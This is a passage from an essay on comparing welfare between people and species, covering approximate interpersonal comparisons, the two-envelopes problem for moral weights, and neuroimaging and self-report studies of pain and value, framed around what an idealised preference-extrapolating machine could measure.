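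A more promising method is to consider several instruments for measuring happiness, none of which we can verify, and to accept only the comparisons on which they all agree. An extrapolator could treat each plausible linking principle as one such instrument. Ann and Ben, for example, both rated their pain at 4 out of 10, with brain activity of 20 in Ann and 30 in Ben. Their pain is equal if equal ratings mean equal pain, and Ben's is worse if equal activity means equal pain. Ben's pain is at least as bad as Ann's on both principles, so the extrapolator could accept that comparison without choosing between them.

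But suppose that Ann's brain activity can reach at most 40 and Ben's at most 90. A third principle measures activity as a share of the person's own maximum. On this principle, Ann is at 50% and Ben at 33%, so Ann's pain is worse. If the machine admits this principle too, it can no longer rank the two pains. The comparisons it can make therefore depend on which principles it has good reason to exclude.

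Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, applies the same approach to gains instead of levels. One change counts as better for society than another only if it produces a larger total gain on every set of utilities that fits the comparisons we can make. A single secure comparison may be enough. Suppose the disaster D has a utility of 0 for Ann and 1 for Ben, and we are sure that Ann would gain at least as much from having P instead of D as Ben would from having L instead of D. Each gain is one unit on the person's own scale, so one of Ben's units is worth at most one of Ann's. That makes L better than P, even though we don't know the exact rate between their units.

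### A chain of brains

Michael St. Jules, who has written about comparing welfare across species, gives a reason to expect comparisons to be more precise between similar brains than between very different ones. He starts with two identical brains, whose feelings match state by state. Now suppose the only difference is that some neurons that contribute to unpleasantness are less sensitive in the second brain, and both brains receive the same pain signals. The first brain's pain is probably at least as bad as the second's. We can then look for a slightly milder pain in the first brain that is no worse than the second brain's pain, which would place the second brain's pain between two pains in the first.

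Perhaps the change in the neurons makes the pain less unpleasant by somewhere between 0 and 0.01. St. Jules suggests that there may be no fact about the exact figure. To compare two brains that differ a lot, we can imagine a series of small changes that turns one into the other, and add up the bounds at each step. In his example, the changes affect unpleasantness as follows:

| Change | Effect of this change | Total effect so far |
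|---|---|---|
| First | +1 to +4 | +1 to +4 |
| Second | −3 to −1 | −2 to +3 |
| Third | +1 to +4 | −1 to +7 |
| Fourth | −3 to −1 | −4 to +6 |
| Fifth | +2 to +3 | −2 to +9 |

After five changes, we can't say whether the last brain's pain is worse or milder than the first brain's. Exchange rates behave similarly, except that the bounds multiply. If each step could change the rate between two people's units by up to 1% either way, 69 steps would leave it between about 0.5 and 1.99, and L would still be better than P. With one more step, the range would include 2, and the options would be unranked.

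The bounds don't always have to widen. As St. Jules notes, making a change worth between +1 and +3 and then reversing it leaves the brain as it was, so the total effect must be 0, even though adding the two ranges would give −2 to +2. There may also be many routes between the same two brains. If one route puts the difference between −2 and +3 and another puts it between +1 and +9, and both are sound, the difference lies between +1 and +3. An extrapolator could examine far more routes than a person could, and might narrow the range a good deal. If a third route put the difference between +4 and +9, it would contradict the first, which would show that the machine had misjudged at least one step.

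Pivato gives an example of how such contradictions arise when people can judge only those who resemble them. Suppose each person's well-being has a number on that person's own scale, and neighbours make these judgments:

- Ann at 9 is worse off than Ben at 8.
- Ben at 8 is worse off than Zara at 7.
- Zara at 7 is worse off than Juan at 6.
- Juan at 6 is worse off than Ann at 5.

Together they imply that Ann is worse off at 9 than at 5. Pivato proves that this can't happen if neighbouring judgments agree wherever they overlap, satisfy a continuity condition, and cover a space of minds without holes. "Without holes" means, roughly, that we can shrink any loop of minds to a single mind through small adjustments. We can then divide a large loop into small ones, each within the range that one person can judge consistently.

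This test is useful but not sufficient. Harsanyi's function V and its rival V*, which triples Ben's units, are both consistent around every loop. A machine could therefore rule out some sets of judgments about small changes and still be left with several that give different exchange rates.

St. Jules's first step also depends on knowing which neurons contribute to unpleasantness and how. Suppose a change halves the activity of all the relevant neurons, including the highest activity they can reach. If total activity determines how bad a pain is, the pain is now half as bad. If activity relative to the maximum determines it, the pain is as bad as before. Without a reason to prefer one of these linking principles, the range for this step has to include both answers, and three such steps leave a factor of 8 undecided. The chain still helps locate disagreements, because it separates changes that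 have the same effect under every plausible principle from those whose effect depends on the principle.

### No fact, or an unknown one

A gap in the ranking can mean that there is no answer, or only that nobody knows the answer. Pivato compares the first case to special relativity, in which two distant events may have no fixed order, however good our clocks are.

The difference matters for chains of small changes. If the 1% at each of 70 steps is a random error about a definite rate, and the errors are independent, most of them will cancel, and the total error will typically be about 8%. L would then almost certainly be better than P. But if there is simply no fact within each 1%, there are no errors to cancel, and the whole range from about 0.5 to 2 stays open. (The errors may also fail to cancel when they share a cause, such as a mistaken linking principle.)

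Whether there is a definite rate for comparing two people's gains also affects what a machine should do when its information runs out. If the rate exists but is unknown, it seems natural to assign probabilities to the possible rates and choose the option with the higher expected total, although averaging over the rates still requires choosing a unit. If no definite rate exists, there is nothing for the probabilities to describe.

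### Two elephants and one human

Brian Tomasik describes the difficulty in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. Two elephants and one human are about to suffer temporary pain, and we can spare either the elephants or the human. There is a 50% chance that each elephant counts as much as the human and a 50% chance that each counts for a quarter as much, because moral weight is proportional to the number of neurons. (The neuron count behind this quarter is out of date, as Tomasik acknowledges, but he keeps it for the sake of the example.)

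| | Human counts as 1: value of helping the elephants | Two elephants count as 1: value of helping the human |
|---|---|---|
| Each animal counts equally | 2 | 1/2 |
| Weight depends on neurons | 1/2 | 2 |
| Average | 5/4 | 5/4 |

Helping the elephants is better by 5/4 to 1 if we fix the human's value at 1, but helping the human is better by 5/4 to 1 if we instead fix the elephants' combined value at 1. This is called the "two-envelopes problem" after a puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as the other. Similar reasoning seems to show that whichever envelope you pick, you should swap it for the other.

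The first calculation assumes that the human's pain matters equally whichever theory is true, and the second assumes this of the elephants' pain. Tomasik argues that we can solve the problem when the uncertainty is factual. If we care only about how fast neurons fire in certain pleasure centres, and have measured this in humans but not yet in elephants, then only the elephants' figure is uncertain, so we should hold the human's fixed.

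Tomasik thinks no such solution exists when the uncertainty is moral. Two theories about how much elephants matter are two utility functions, and multiplying one by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks the options. If we multiply the neuron theory's utilities by 1,000, though, the expected values become 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants. He concludes that this is the problem of interpersonal comparison in another form. The 0-to-1 rule makes the two options equal here, but he doesn't accept it in general. He would rather treat the theories as factions in a parliament that bargain over resources.

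### Holding human welfare fixed

The same difficulty greatly affects charitable spending. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, St. Jules discusses an example from Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken counts 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it doesn't count at all. If we fix the human's value, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans. If we fix the chicken's value instead, a human might be worth an astronomical number of chickens, so helping the humans is better almost regardless of how many humans and chickens are involved.

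Rethink Priorities, a research organization, faced this objection when its Moral Weights Project estimated the welfare capacities of farmed animals relative to those of humans. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (Shiller 2024) is a personal defence of the method. The project assumes that only pleasure and pain matter, and treats brain size and behaviour as evidence of how much of them an animal can feel, so most of its uncertainty is factual. It also fixes human welfare at 1, because people know from their own experience how bad a pricked finger feels, and learning that chickens suffer more than expected shouldn't change that.

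St. Jules was sceptical of such comparisons until late 2023 but now agrees that human welfare should be the unit. He thinks we value our experiences directly, and that theories of consciousness are attempts to explain those experiences and find similar ones elsewhere. He acknowledges that the problem returns when people have more than one reference point. Suppose someone thinks a certain pain is equally likely to matter twice as much as a certain frustrated wish or half as much. If they hold the value of the wish fixed, the pain matters 1.25 times as much on average, but if they hold the value of the pain fixed, the wish does. For such cases, he suggests calculating separately for each reference point and combining the results by something like Tomasik's parliament.

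In the discussion of Shiller's post, critics imagined a human and an alien who each hold their own species' welfare fixed. Each could conclude that the other's species matters more, even though their positions are alike. Defenders replied that the two have different evidence, since each knows only its own experiences, and that consistent prior probabilities would limit such results. If human and alien pain could each have a strength of 1 or 2, and you find that yours is 2, you know the alien's pain can't be twice as strong. A critic answered that this requires assigning probabilities to how strong experiences would be before anyone had felt one, and that nobody had tried to do so.

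That objection is especially serious for comparisons between two people. Suppose one of Ben's units is equally likely to be worth one of Ann's or four. If Ann holds her own units fixed, Ben's expected loss from L is 2.5 and her gain is 2, so she concludes that P is better. If Ben holds his fixed, Ann's expected gain is 1.25 and his loss is 1, so he concludes that L is better. Each therefore favors the option that is better for the other. An extrapolator that models both has no reason to hold Ann's units fixed rather than Ben's. Tomasik's factual solution would work if the machine could determine how intense Ann's and Ben's feelings are in each possible case, but that requires more than the ratio between them.

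Sen's method avoids the choice of unit, because a ranking that holds at every admissible rate holds whichever person's units we use. The method doesn't rank helping the elephants above or below helping the human, and it doesn't rank P above or below L if the rate could be anywhere from 1 to 4. But it ignores how likely each rate is. If we were 99% sure that each elephant counts as much as a human, helping the elephants would have the higher expected value whether we fixed the human's value or the elephants'. Sen's method would still leave the two options unranked as long as the other theory remained admissible.

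## What brain measurements and self-reports have shown so far

Brain measurements and self-reports could narrow the range of admissible exchange rates, or make some rates more likely than others. But to help compare Ann with Ben, a measurement has to track differences between people. A scanner might correctly show that Ann and Ben were each in more pain this morning than they are now, without showing which of them was in more pain this morning. Most of the relevant research is about pain, because researchers can apply the same heat or pressure to many people and ask each how much it hurts.

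In an experiment from *Neural indicators of perceptual variability of pain across species*, 96 people rated their pain, and each person's average rating fell between 3.1 and 8.1. The same stimulus may hurt some people far more than others, or people may mean different things by the same numbers.

### From 17 people to 101

In *Neural correlates of interindividual differences in the subjective experience of pain* (2003), Coghill, McHaffie and Yen used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. They applied heat to 17 people for 30 seconds at a time, and the pain ratings ranged from about 1 to 9 out of 10. The highly sensitive people showed more activity than the least sensitive in several parts of the cortex, including the anterior cingulate cortex, Sevilla's example of a region linked to pain. The thalamus, which passes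 signals from the spinal cord to the cortex, didn't show the same difference. In Wake Forest's *Brain imaging confirms that people feel pain differently* (2003), Coghill suggested that the spinal cord may process painful signals in much the same way in everyone, and that people's experiences start to differ in the brain.

Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, looked for a pattern of activity across many brain regions that predicts how much pain people report. In the first of their four studies, 20 people received heat at four levels, from harmless warmth to a pain they rated 7 on a 9-point scale. A computer program found the weighted combination of activity that best predicted the ratings. For people whose data the program hadn't used, the predictions missed by about one point on average. The researchers then applied the same weights,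 which they called a signature, to 94 other people. In the second study, the signature distinguished painful heat from warmth with 93% sensitivity and specificity. In another, it responded much more to painful heat than to a photograph of a former partner who had rejected the participant. A strong opioid painkiller cut its response by 53%.

The signature did best when it compared scans from the same person. In the second study, it always identified which of two scans of the same person was taken during pain. It made more mistakes when it applied a single threshold to everybody. Wager and colleagues explain that comparing scans within one person doesn't require people to use the rating scale in the same way. In the first study, they also adjusted the temperature to each person. If Ann called 44°C a 5 and Ben called 47°C a 5, the program had to treat those pains as equal, so it couldn't show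 whether one hurt more. They write that clinical use "would require calibration across persons".

Nineteen years after his first study, Coghill took part in a larger one that contradicted it. In *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022) applied heat of 48°C to 101 adolescents and adults, whose ratings ran from 0.07 to 10. All the participants showed the signature, but the strength of its response had almost no correlation with their ratings (0.002, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A model trained on the new scans reached only 0.13, which could easily be chance. The scans were still sensitive enough to distinguish 48°C from 47°C within individuals and to track differences between people in how loud a tone seemed. The researchers also tested cold pain in 73 people and again found no link between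 brain activity and differences in ratings.

Hoeppli and colleagues still think that people's pain really differs. The more and less sensitive groups were similar in anxiety, depression and other traits that might affect ratings. The least sensitive group also needed a larger rise in temperature from 43°C before their ratings reliably went up. Someone who merely prefers low numbers should notice a rise as soon as anyone else, so this is some evidence that the groups differ in more than their use of the scale. But this evidence is about how finely people distinguish temperatures, so it has the same weakness as Edgeworth's unit.

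### What larger samples added

*Interindividual differences in pain can be explained by fMRI* (Gim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) challenged this result, reporting a weak but real link between the scans of 124 people and their ratings. In *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined six datasets from China, the United States and South Korea, covering 1,046 people. They built a model from the scans of 199 people who had all received laser pulses of the same energy, and used it to predict the ratings of 200 others.

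To make the correlations easier to interpret, I converted each one into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher predicted rating actually gives the higher rating. These chances are in the last column below, and they assume that predictions and ratings jointly follow a bell curve.

| Model and people tested | People | Correlation with ratings | Right about who rates higher |
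|---|---|---|---|
| Wager's signature, Hoeppli's participants | 101 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Hoeppli's own model, same participants | 101 | 0.13 | 54% |
| Gim's model, Gim's participants | 124 | 0.25 | 58% |
| Zhang's model, Gim's participants | 124 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Zhang's model, participants held back for testing | 200 | 0.50 | 67% |

The best of these models is correct about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. Combining the scans with questionnaires and other tests of sensitivity raised the correlation to 0.61, which corresponds to being correct about 71% of the time. The model also worked to some extent for pressure on the fingernails and for a small group of older people, some of whom had chronic pain after shingles.

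Zhang and colleagues can also partly explain why earlier studies disagreed. When they trained their model on only about 100 people, it accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings, much as Gim's model did. With 70 people or fewer, it did worse than guessing the average rating for everyone. With 199, it accounted for more than 20%. So Hoeppli's study may have been too small to find a link of this size, although it was six times as large as Coghill's.

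Even this modest success may partly reflect something other than pain. Some people give high ratings to everything, including sounds and flashes of light, and a model could do fairly well by detecting that habit. The habit probably isn't the whole explanation, because brain activity tracked differences in ratings better for pain than for touch, hearing or sight. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pain may simply attract more attention than the other stimuli, and they had no data to check this.

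The most recent large study is less encouraging. *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals* (Tiemann, Bott and colleagues, 2026) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers gave 161 people in Munich 80 brief laser pulses each, repeated the experiment about four weeks later, and tested their findings on data from 111 people in Beijing.

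| Difference in ratings | Variation explained in Munich | Explained when tested in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| One person from moment to moment | About 8% | About 13% |
| One person between the two sessions | 25–27% | No second session to test |
| Between people | 14–17% | About 0% |

In Munich, people with a larger brain response about 375 milliseconds after the pulse tended to give higher ratings, and this was still true four weeks later. The second session tested the same people, so it wasn't an independent replication. If those with large responses happened to prefer high numbers, the coincidence would show up again. The data from Beijing provided a better test, and they didn't show the link.

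However, the Beijing participants were also younger and received fewer than half as many pulses. Their scale ran from "no sensation" to the worst pain imaginable, while the Munich scale ran from "no pain" to the most a person could tolerate. EEG is also poor at detecting activity deep in the brain, so the failure doesn't refute the fMRI results. But the failure does mean that a link between brain activity and ratings in one group may not hold in another, even if it is stable over time.

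One EEG measure, the variability of a person's brain activity, has replicated better. Zhang, Geng and Hu (2025), in *Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity*, combined six datasets with 633 people and found that this variability tracks how well a person can tell different intensities of pain apart. But again, that ability is different from how much pain the person feels.

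### A different pattern in each brain

Researchers might predict pain better with a separate model for each person. For *Personalized brain decoding of spontaneous pain in individuals with chronic pain* (2026), Lee, Jo and colleagues scanned two patients repeatedly for more than half a year. For one of them, a personal model's predictions correlated with the patient's pain reports at 0.40 to 0.61, depending on whether the researchers compared sessions, scans or minutes. According to AlphaGalileo's *Discovering the “Brain Fingerprints” of Chronic Pain*, each patient had a unique pattern, and larger studies will have to determine whether people with the same kind of chronic pain share features.

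In *Individual variability in brain representations of pain*, Kohoutová, Atlas and colleagues examined such differences in a much larger group. They trained a separate model to predict pain for each of 404 people and checked their conclusions in 124 others. Some brain regions contributed to the predictions in much the same way in everyone, while the contributions of others, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (an area behind the forehead), varied much more between people.

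This complicates the search for a linking principle. Sevilla's type correspondence requires equally intense pains in Ann and Ben to have something in common, but the common feature may be more abstract than activity in a particular region. A machine that learned Ann's pattern from her reports and Ben's from his would measure each person's pain very well, but it would still need a way to match the two scales. Regions that behave similarly in everyone are the obvious place to look for one.

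### Value signals and money

Research on choice has had a similar aim. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, are more active when people consider options they value more. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* notes that such activity tracks the value people place on delayed rewards and on sharing money with others. A common formula for the value today of an amount A after a delay of D days is

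V = A / (1 + kD)

where a larger k means more impatience. If Ann's k is 1/60 and Ben's is 1/30, $60 in 30 days is worth $40 today to Ann and $30 to Ben. We can estimate k from a person's choices and then check which brain activity rises and falls with V. But V is in today's dollars, so the formula leaves open how much a dollar today matters to Ann compared with Ben.

This activity also may not represent amounts of value at all. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* points out that people might choose by finding the feature on which the options differ most, such as price, and picking the option that does better on it. This shortcut often leads to the same choices as comparing total values, so the activity could correlate with value even in a brain that never puts its options on a single scale.

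In 2009, Ian Krajbich and colleagues showed that even an inaccurate brain measurement of value can be useful. Their paper, *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, deals with a group deciding whether to pay for something everyone will share. If people's taxes depend on how much they say the good is worth to them, they have a reason to understate it. The experimenters assigned each participant a high or low value for an abstract public good and used fMRI to guess which it was. The guesses were only somewhat better than chance, but the experimenters based each participant's payment on both the guess and the participant's own statement, so that telling the truth was the best strategy.

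A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose the scanner guesses correctly 60% of the time, and Ben pays $30 whenever his statement doesn't match the guess. If he is honest, he pays 40% of the time, or $12 on average. If he lies, he pays 60% of the time, or $18 on average. Lying costs him an extra $6 on average, so it isn't worth it if it saves him only $5 in tax. The organizers could refund $12 to everybody so honest people lose nothing on average.

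A machine could use this method to find out what people would pay without relying on their honesty, which is an improvement on asking them. But the method measures gains in dollars, so it assumes money as the common unit, and $5 may matter more to Ben than $10 does to Ann.

### Neurons that change their scale

A more direct approach would be to count nerve impulses. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* says that the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher defines subjective value as the average firing rate of certain groups of neurons, in impulses per second. Impulses per second might look like the missing common unit, because a second is the same length for Ann and Ben.

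Neurons that respond to value adjust to the range of values on offer. *Range-Adapting Representation of Economic Value in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2009) demonstrated this with recordings from monkeys choosing between juices. When the range of values was wide, a given increase in value changed the neurons' firing rates by less, so they used roughly the same span of rates for a wide range as for a narrow one. This adjustment makes sensible use of the limited range of rates at which a neuron can fire.

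Suppose a neuron of Ann's fires 5 times a second for the worst offer, which is worth nothing, and 45 times for the best, and that its rate rises evenly in between. For an offer worth v when the best is worth m, it fires at

5 + 40 × v/m

| Prizes on offer | Rate for $5 | Rate for $10 | Change in rate for an extra $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $10 | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| $0 to $50 | 9 | 13 | 4 |

An extra $5 changes the firing rate by 20 impulses per second in the first situation and by only 4 in the second, though nothing suggests that Ann now cares only a fifth as much about money. So an impulse per second isn't a fixed unit of value, even for her. If Ann is choosing among prizes of up to $10 and Ben among prizes of up to $50, her neuron fires 25 times a second when she considers $5, and his fires at the same rate when he considers $25.

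We could correct for this if we knew the range, but we would need a unit to measure the range in. If everything mattered three times as much to Ben, both v and m would triple, and v/m would stay the same. A neuron that adapts completely therefore gives no information about the factor we need. It applies something like the 0-to-1 rule to the options currently available, so it has the same fault as Mennen's rescaling, in which an impossible option changed the result. Other signals may adapt less. An extrapolator would have to look for those, or for a trace of how far each neuron had adapted.

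### What people mean by a number

People answering the same survey have to decide for themselves what its numbers mean. Many pain scales run up to the strongest sensation imaginable, so someone who can imagine worse pain may give a lower rating to the same burn. Something similar happened to Ben's utilities when he read about a paradise he had never thought of. The distances between numbers are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues warn that a pain rated 4 on the usual 0-to-10 scale may not be exactly twice as intense as one rated 2.

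Removing the upper limit creates another problem, which is that some people give extremely large answers. In *Overstatement in happiness reporting with ordinal, bounded scale*, 30 people reported how happy various sums of money made them, sometimes on a scale from 1 to 9 and sometimes with any whole number from zero up. To compare the two kinds of answers, the researchers discarded the extremely large numbers and rescaled the remaining open-ended answers to fit between 1 and 9. Had they kept the extremely large numbers, all the other answers would have been pushed towards the bottom of the scale. Ng had met the same difficulty with his students in Beijing.

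Daniel Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure differences in how people use rating scales directly in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023). They gave about 3,350 online participants calibration questions that should have the same correct answer for everybody, such as how dark a shape on the screen is. Participants used the scales in substantially different ways, and the differences were related to characteristics such as age and education. Correcting for them changed the conclusions of some standard analyses of well-being.

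An example shows how much such a correction could matter to Ann and Ben. Suppose they rate how their lives would go under the options P and L, and that Ann's rating is 2 points higher under L while Ben's is 1 point lower. Taken at face value, the ratings favor L. But they have also rated three grey circles for darkness:

| Circle | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 4 |
| Medium | 5 | 5 |
| Dark | 8 | 6 |

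Ben uses a third as many points as Ann to rate the same differences in darkness. If he rates his life in the same cautious way, his loss of 1 point equals 3 of Ann's points, and P is better.

The correction assumes that Ben uses numbers for his life the way he uses them for circles, which he may not. It also assumes that the circles look much the same to Ann and Ben. That is a fair assumption about eyesight, but we can't give Ann and Ben the same feeling to rate.

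Vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people, bear more directly on comparisons between people. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues reported that survey respondents in China claimed to have more say in their government than respondents in Mexico did. The researchers also asked both groups to rate the same imaginary citizens. When they used those ratings to correct for differences in how people used the scale, the order of the two countries reversed. The correction is persuasive for political influence, which is a fact about a country's institutions, but less secure for happiness. If Ben says that a man in a vignette who has lost his job is doing quite well, Ben may tend to use high numbers, or he may believe that losing a job isn't so bad. If he believes it isn't so bad, correcting for scale use would remove a real difference between him and Ann.

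### The case for trusting the numbers

Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald make a practical case for self-reported ratings in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022). They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia over many years. The lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, partner or neighborhood, the more likely they were to leave later. The link was close to linear, and a single rating of feelings predicted leaving better than a set of economic and social facts did.

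If people picked their numbers at random, none of this would happen, so the ratings clearly carry information. They may carry some about differences between people, since someone who says 3 is more likely to leave a job than someone else who says 7. But leaving depends on how a person's reasons for going compare with her reasons for staying, so Jevons's person with a thousand times the sensitivity would leave at the same point. The straight line could therefore appear whether people who give the same number have equally strong feelings or feelings of very different strengths.

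In *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* (2020), the philosopher Michael Plant argues that different people's self-reports are comparable. He suggests that respondents want to be understood, so they look for the interpretation of the scale that everyone else would naturally choose. They would then space the numbers evenly and take the ends of the scale to be about the best and worst that people actually experience. Plant also thinks that evolution has probably given people similar capacities for feeling, and that any remaining differences would largely cancel out when we compare averages of large groups.

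This seems reasonable for many questions of public policy. If a program raises the average rating of 10,000 people by a point and lowers that of another 10,000 by half a point, individual quirks are unlikely to explain the difference unless the groups differ systematically in how they feel or answer. The argument is much weaker for two people, because their quirks don't average out. It is also hard for Ben to place himself on a scale that covers everybody's feelings when he has only ever had his own.

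### Testing brains against reports

Researchers decide which brain activity measures pain by checking it against people's ratings, so doubts about the ratings also apply to the brain measurements. Suppose a burn hurts Ann and Ben equally, with a true intensity of 6. Ann rates it 6, but Ben, who dislikes making a fuss, rates it 3.

| | Ann | Ben | Average error against ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| True intensity | 6 | 6 | |
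| Rating | 6 | 3 | |
| Scanner that detects pain and reticence | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Scanner that detects only pain | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |

The scanner that measures pain perfectly gets the worse score, so a researcher who had only the ratings would prefer the one that reproduces Ben's reticence. Even a perfect correlation between scans and ratings would therefore show, by itself, only that the scanner can predict what people say, not that equal ratings mean equal pain.

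The same problem affects attempts to clean up the brain data. *Reduction of inter-individual variance in functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Goltermann and Büchel, 2024) reports that removing some of the variation between people's scans improves the prediction of their pain ratings. Some of that variation probably reflects blood flow or other things unrelated to pain. But if some of it reflects real differences in pain that don't appear in people's ratings, removing that part would also improve the prediction.

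Other evidence can make this reasoning slightly less circular. If Ben also gives low ratings to bright lights and loud sounds, his 3 for the burn is more likely to reflect a habit of rating things low. Zhang and colleagues mention that when they corrected for such habits statistically in an earlier analysis, the results were more specific to pain. Their model also predicted how much relief people got from a placebo or from electrical stimulation of the nerves, though it hadn't been built to do so. But they calculated relief by subtracting one rating from another. Subtraction corrects for a habit of always answering 2 points too low, but not for a habit of using only half the scale, which would still distort comparisons of people's gains.

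Researchers disagree about what to do when a brain scan conflicts with a patient's report. Wager and colleagues hoped that signatures like theirs might eventually help confirm pain when there is reason to doubt what a patient says. Hoeppli and colleagues prefer the old clinical rule that pain is whatever the patient says it is. For a patient who can't speak, a scan may well be the best evidence available.

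## What a perfect model of two minds would leave open

Weak signals, small samples and reliance on what people say limit today's brain research, but they might not limit an extrapolator. Suppose it has exact models of Ann's and Ben's brains and knows every law of psychology, every choice either of them would make and everything either would say. In *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, Barta (2021) imagines artificial agents whose minds anyone can inspect, and expects this to make their subjective values "transparent and measurable". Such values would certainly be transparent, but it is harder to say whether we could measure Ann's and Ben's on the same scale. The extrapolator's knowledge of brains, psychological laws, choices and speech each bears on that question differently.

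### What their choices would settle

Even one person's choices don't settle what she wants unless we assume something about how she makes them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which says how much she wants each outcome, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Suppose the machine knows exactly what Ann would do in every situation, and that she always takes L over P. At least three accounts of her fit:

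- Ann wants L and is good at getting what she wants.
- Ann wants P and reliably does the opposite of what would get it.
- Ann wants nothing and just behaves this way.

Simplicity doesn't rule out the last two accounts. A program for the second only has to reverse Ann's wants and her planner, so it is hardly longer than a program for the first. The third is simpler than any realistic account of a person with human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine has to start from "normative assumptions" about people's wants or their rationality, which it can't derive from observation alone. Their result concerns behaviour. A machine that could also see how Ann's brain produces her choices would have more evidence, but it would still need a rule for what in a brain counts as wanting.

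If we grant that rule and assume that people mostly pursue what they want, the machine can work out vNM utilities for Ann and for Ben. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the arbitrary unit of each person's scale unproblematic, and they are right when the machine serves only one person. If it serves both Ann and Ben, it still lacks the exchange rate between their scales.

Observing more of Ann's choices won't reveal how her gain compares with Ben's, because in each choice she weighs one of her own wants against another. Even if she gives up something for Ben's sake, that shows how much she cares about him, not how much he gains.

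### What the workings would add

People who make the same choices can still differ inside, as Mack and Jenny do. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, describes a similar pair. Bob hates running and most other things to varying degrees, while Bob* loves all of them but ranks them in the same order, with the same gaps between them.

Williams thinks that Bob* plainly has a stronger desire to run than Bob. He worries that his own earlier theory, on which people have the desires that make them most reasonable, would not capture this difference, because the two men have the same evidence and behave alike. He therefore also considers their feelings. Running is unpleasant for Bob and pleasant for Bob*, and a reasonable person's desires fit such feelings.

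An extrapolator could detect this difference if it knew which brain states were pleasant, and how pleasant. Williams says that pleasantness steers behaviour even when people aren't deciding anything, as when someone resolves to save the rest of a chocolate bar and then absent-mindedly eats another piece. This effect on behaviour helps to show which of Ann's feelings are more pleasant than others. To compare her feelings with Ben's, Williams assumes that everyone's feelings come from the same range, much as one might assume that everyone's colour experiences come from the same set of colours. That seems reasonable, but the extrapolator would still have to find out where each person's brain states fall in that range.

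Looking inside Ann's and Ben's brains gives the machine quantities that don't depend on how we scale anyone's utility. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 3, he has as many neurons as before and they fire just as often. We can count neurons and impulses in the same units for Ann and for Ben. So the machine now has several common units, and it needs a linking principle to determine which one to use.

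*Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) argues that brain data can inform judgments of welfare only with an explicit model of what the brain computes and a defended normative standard. An extrapolator would have the model, but it would still need the standard if, as the paper argues, no brain measurement can settle which of a person's choices count towards her welfare.

### The utility mole

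Even a reliable public sign of satisfaction may not show how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, imagines that everybody has a pale pink "utility mole" in the middle of the forehead, which turns bluer as they feel more satisfied overall. Suppose Ann's mole turns bright cobalt blue when she receives $500, and Ben's reaches the same shade only when he receives $500,000. Piper denies that this would show they are equally satisfied at those moments. The same blue might go with far more satisfaction in Ben than in Ann.

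In the chapter that contains this example, *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper concludes that comparisons are impossible even in theory, although there may still be a fact about whether two people are equally satisfied. Piper thinks the obstacle is that the satisfaction belongs to different subjects, not that it is hidden.

The mole shows that we need a linking principle even for a sign that everyone can see, but the stronger conclusion doesn't follow. Anna, whose brain is physically identical to Ann's, is also a different subject from Ann. Yet if people with identical brains feel alike, the same blue on both their foreheads means the same satisfaction. So comparing Ben with Ann is difficult because his brain is different and we have no rule for matching it to hers, not simply because he is somebody else.

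An extrapolator could also trace what turns the mole blue. It might find that the colour depends on brain activity as a share of the person's own maximum, much as some neurons adapt their firing to the range of values on offer. We would then have to ask whether this activity is the satisfaction itself or only another sign of it. A hedonic realist expects the final answer to be some property of the brain that makes the feeling as strong as it is.

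### Four measures of the same change

Several properties could play that role, and they can disagree even if we measure each one perfectly. Suppose that moving from P to L makes Ann feel better and Ben feel worse, and that the machine finds the following:

- Ann has 50 million neurons that respond to how pleasant things are, and 12% of them fire one more impulse per second under L.
- Ben has 100 million such neurons, and 9% of them fire one fewer.
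- Ann would walk up to 8 km to get L instead of P, and Ben would walk up to 5 km to get P instead of L.
- Ann's gain consists of 8 noticeable steps and Ben's loss of 10.

Ann's gain is two of her vNM units and Ben's loss is one of his, so each measure implies an exchange rate.

| What we compare | Ann's gain | Ben's loss | One of Ben's units, in Ann's | Larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in impulses per second | 6 million | 9 million | 3 | P |
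| Share of the neurons involved | 12% | 9% | 1.5 | L |
| Distance each would walk | 8 km | 5 km | 1.25 | L |
| Noticeable steps | 8 | 10 | 2.5 | P |

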